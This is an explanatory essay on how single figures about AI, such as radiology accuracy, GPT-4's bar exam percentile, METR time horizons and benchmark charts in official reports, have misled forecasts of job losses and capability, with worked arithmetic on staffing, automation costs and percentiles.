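Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, made the forecast at a conference in Toronto. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) quotes him as calling it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform people in radiology within five years. He allowed ten years at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on the stage objected. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognizing images, the kind of data radiologists interpret.

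Radiology grew instead. Lohr reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had increased by 55% since the forecast, to more than 400. The number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 a recruiting company counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days.

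Accuracy at reading images doesn't measure most of what determines how many radiologists a country employs. Most AI tools look for one kind of abnormality, so a program that finds lung lesions better than any radiologist may still miss a broken rib. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI system missed a diagnosis.

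Demand also grew, with caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster. Suppose a department has 100 radiologists who spend half of their time reading scans. If AI cuts the time per scan by 20%, 90 radiologists can do the same work. But if the number of scans then rises by 25%, total reading time returns to its original level (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the department needs all 100 again.

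The Mayo Clinic took the forecast seriously but didn't stop hiring. Its radiology leaders set up a group to study the technology, and the department now has a 40-person AI team. One of its tools measures the volume of a kidney, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists, and the advice was riskier. Radiologists often train for five or six years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have begun to reduce the supply around 2021. If three in every 100 radiologists retired each year and nobody replaced them, 85 would be left after five years. If the number of scans also rose by 25%, each remaining radiologist would have to read 47% more (1.25 / 0.85 ≈ 1.47).

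Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that his forecast had been too broad because he had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects radiologists and AI to read most scans together.

To predict staffing, forecasters need a trial that measures several things. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to breast cancer screening with or without AI, and compared the cancers found, the false alarms and the radiologists' workload. With AI, radiologists found more cancers with a similar rate of false alarms and far fewer readings. Most of the saving came from having one radiologist instead of two read the scans that AI rated low-risk. If AI sends 90% of scans to a single reader, 1,000 scans need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, which is 45% fewer. As long as at least one radiologist has to read every scan, the saving can't exceed 50%,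 however accurate the AI becomes.

### GPT-4 and the top 10% of bar exam takers

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) documents how news outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure and discussed what it meant for the profession. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* also put the model in the 90th percentile.

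The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it calculated GPT-4's. Martínez found that GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart from Illinois's February exam. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took it in Illinois were repeating it. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored about 34 points above the February median but only 16 above the July median.

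Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile in three other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took it in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The percentage in the last row is lower because it leaves out people who failed. If GPT-4 outscores 62 of 100 first-time takers, and 27 of those 62 fail, then it outscores 35 of the 73 who pass, or 48%.

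The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez's estimates for the last two groups also depend on scores following a bell curve. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded, so GPT-4's true percentile could differ from these estimates too. Even the lower estimates are far above the previous model, GPT-3.5, which scored around the 10th percentile.

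The July figure is best for comparing GPT-4 with people who take the exam, and the last row is better for comparing it with qualified lawyers. Neither figure measures performance at legal work. The exam tests general principles rather than the law of any one state, and people take it without books, while GPT-4 had learned from a huge amount of text. Martínez warned that an inflated percentile could lead lawyers, or people who don't have a lawyer, to trust AI with cases it would handle badly.

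### Time horizons as forecasts of job losses

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes half of the time. Many accounts of it leave out the success rate or the fact that most of the tasks come from software. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* summarized the finding as "AI Autonomy is Doubling Fast".

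Readings of the chart also affect business. In a passage on how people have used it, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes chief executives who radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The article points out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.

METR had encouraged part of this reading. In a March 2025 comment on the US government's AI action plan, it cited its forthcoming research on time horizons as evidence that AI was becoming more capable of "long-duration autonomous work". By January 2026, one of the researchers who worked on the measure had published a list of its limits (METR (2026)).

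Many tasks are worth automating only if the AI almost always succeeds. The METR note gives a 98% success rate as an example of what is needed when reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. By the rough rule used earlier for higher success rates, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks that take up to about 49 minutes.

Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human work. Suppose an agent needs ten corrections on a project and each takes a person six minutes, for an hour in total. If a better agent needs only five, but the mistakes are subtler and each takes twelve minutes to fix, the person still spends an hour.

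The horizon is much shorter for some other kinds of work. METR found it was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to 24 minutes to an hour for those tasks. For making coffee in a real kitchen, the METR note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

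METR points out that most jobs also involve other people. A project that takes a person three months usually involves meetings, changing instructions and colleagues' work, and none of METR's tasks include these. So an agent with a three-month horizon might be able to do such a project alone, or it might need a manager's constant help.

Even within software, time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's curve doesn't account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, so it describes a task of typical difficulty. An agent that can do a typical one-hour task may still fail many harder tasks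 that also take an hour.

The reanalysis also found that four different growth curves fit the past equally well but give different dates for very long tasks. Forecasts built on the trend are just as sensitive to their assumptions. According to the METR note, changing only a well-known forecast's assumption about how much easier each doubling gets moves its predicted date for fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050. A company that plans to close a department in 2029 because of the chart is relying mostly on that assumption.

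### Which tasks are worth automating?

Forecasts of job losses often count tasks that are "exposed" to AI, meaning AI might be able to do them. One study found that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks, but that figure doesn't show whether automation would be profitable for an employer.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, added the cost for one kind of AI, computer vision. They identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They asked people who knew the tasks how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of an AI system that accurate, and compared it with wages over five years.

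Take a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. That work costs the bakery $14,400 a year, or $2,880 per baker. Svanberg and colleagues assume that a vision system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, and they discount future amounts by 5% a year. Five annual payments are then worth about 4.55 times one payment, so the number of bakers needed to break even is:

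(1,765,000 + 4.55 × 242,840) / (4.55 × 2,880) ≈ 219

This estimate leaves out data and computing costs, which would raise the break-even number further. With a much smaller engineering team, which Svanberg and colleagues estimate would cost $165,000 plus $122,840 a year, the system would break even at about 55 bakers. In either case, a bakery with five bakers would spend less by having them keep checking the flour.

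Across US businesses outside farming, they found:

| | Exposed to computer vision | Worth automating |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least one such task | 36% | 8% |
| Share of all pay | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the pay for all exposed tasks. The result was fairly robust. Changing any one cost assumption raised the share to 33% at most, and combining free data, free computing and a small team raised it to only 49%.

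MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024) then applied the 23% figure too broadly, saying that AI would displace "only one-quarter of potential tasks–and jobs" in the near term. A reader could easily take this to mean a quarter of all jobs and expect too many losses, when the tasks worth automating accounted for 0.4% of pay. The claim could also lead readers to expect too few losses, because the study covered only computer vision and chatbots were already spreading through offices.

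The 23% also assumes that each firm builds its own system. If 44 of these small bakeries shared a system, they would break even. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which explains the research to policy readers, predicts a disruptive first phase, as firms automate tasks where it is already profitable, and a slower second phase that depends on lower costs or new business models.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheaper to stop short of full automation. Suppose raising a system's accuracy from 90% to 95% costs $10,000 and saves $15,000 in wages, while going from 95% to 99% costs $100,000 and saves $12,000. The firm should stop at 95% and have people handle the rest.

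In this model, it was worthwhile for individual firms to automate work accounting for about 11% of the pay for exposed vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one system can serve every firm that does the task. The two studies calculate the share differently, so the fall from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive in two years.

### How official reports present the numbers

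Governments often learn about AI from reports that condense hundreds of results into a few charts. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, leads with the finding that AI is "surpassing human-level performance". Its chart sets the human score on each benchmark at 100% and plots AI scores since 2012 relative to it. AI scores above 100% on several benchmarks.

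Putting every benchmark on one scale, as a percentage of the human score, hides how often AI and people fail. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, the best AI scored 66.3% and people scored 72.35%, which put AI at 92% of the human level. On another test, people might score 98% and AI 96%. That AI would be at 98% of the human level, even though it fails twice as often as people do. The 100% line also means something different for each benchmark, since each has its own human baseline.

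Someone who read only the headline wouldn't expect several of the chapter's results. The best model read analog clocks correctly 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in a simulation but only 12% of real household tasks.

One of the chapter's own warnings seems to rest on a misread number. The chapter states that as many as 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. But the chart behind the claim is labelled "precision@50", which normally means that someone checked the 50 questions a program had flagged as most suspicious. If so, 21 of those 50 questions (42%) were invalid, and these known faults make up 1.6% of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. The true share could be higher, but the chart is not evidence that it is 42%.

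*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, cites the AI Index's finding that AI scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench rose from 4% to 72% in one year. The report gives no human score for comparison. A month later, OpenAI said that a widely used version of the benchmark was no longer useful, because models had been trained on some of the problems and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

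The same White House report states that the length of tasks AI can "successfully complete" has doubled every seven months for six years. The sentence leaves out the 50% success rate and the limit to software tasks, though both are in the title of the chart below it. An official who reads only the text might conclude that AI can be trusted with a five-hour task, when the chart shows it failing half of such tasks. The report does say that agents can't yet carry out substantial projects alone or replace a remote executive assistant. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which experts write for governments, states the success rate beside the task length.

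### When one number makes AI look worse than it is

The seven-month doubling time also made AI progress look slower than it turned out to be. METR extended the trend and predicted a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 would have given about 16 hours by November 2026. But the best models had reached about 40 hours by then, and their horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

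The long-run average had not allowed for progress speeding up. The new figures are uncertain too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that the best models had nearly exhausted even its enlarged set of tasks. If the doubling time is right but the 40-hour figure is off by a factor of two, the 2027 date would move by 3.6 months.

Some forecasts and estimates also made AI look worse than later evidence did. They include ARC Prize's expectation that AI would keep needing more moves than people, the estimate that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, and the highest estimates of agents' hourly costs.

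People now rely on the number of radiologists as a single measure, much as Hinton relied on accuracy. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* cites a professional forecast that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% in 30 years. The economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez concludes more broadly that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium term, unless AI learns to do everything people can. The Council of Economic Advisers suggests that radiology may illustrate Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount people use.

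They may be right, but the number of radiologists doesn't measure how well AI reads scans. It also depends on an aging population, a shortage that existed for other reasons, and insurance rules that protect the jobs of radiologists but not those of customer service agents. If Medicare began to pay for scans that no physician had read, hospitals might need fewer radiologists even if the AI hadn't improved.

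### How often does this happen?

These cases can't show how often single numbers mislead people, because they are well known partly for having gone wrong. A hospital that bought an AI system based on one accuracy figure and was happy with it would rarely make the news. Five failures could come from ten decisions or from 5,000. The cases also can't show whether people overrate AI more often than they underrate it, since famous failed predictions are easier to find than missed opportunities.

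The review of 115 human baselines by Wei and colleagues comes closer to showing how often single-number comparisons mislead people, but it measures how well researchers tested the humans. Those can differ, because a poor baseline does little harm if nobody relies on it, and a reader can still be misled by applying a good one to the wrong job.

To estimate how often single-number comparisons mislead decision-makers, researchers could list every claim in one year's major reports that AI had matched or beaten people, without knowing how each had turned out. They could then find the budgets, hiring plans and laws that cited those claims and check the results several years later. If 60 decisions relied on a single number and 15 went wrong because of something it left out, the rate would be 25%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Researchers would also need to follow similar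 decisions based on several measures, since some of those would go wrong too.
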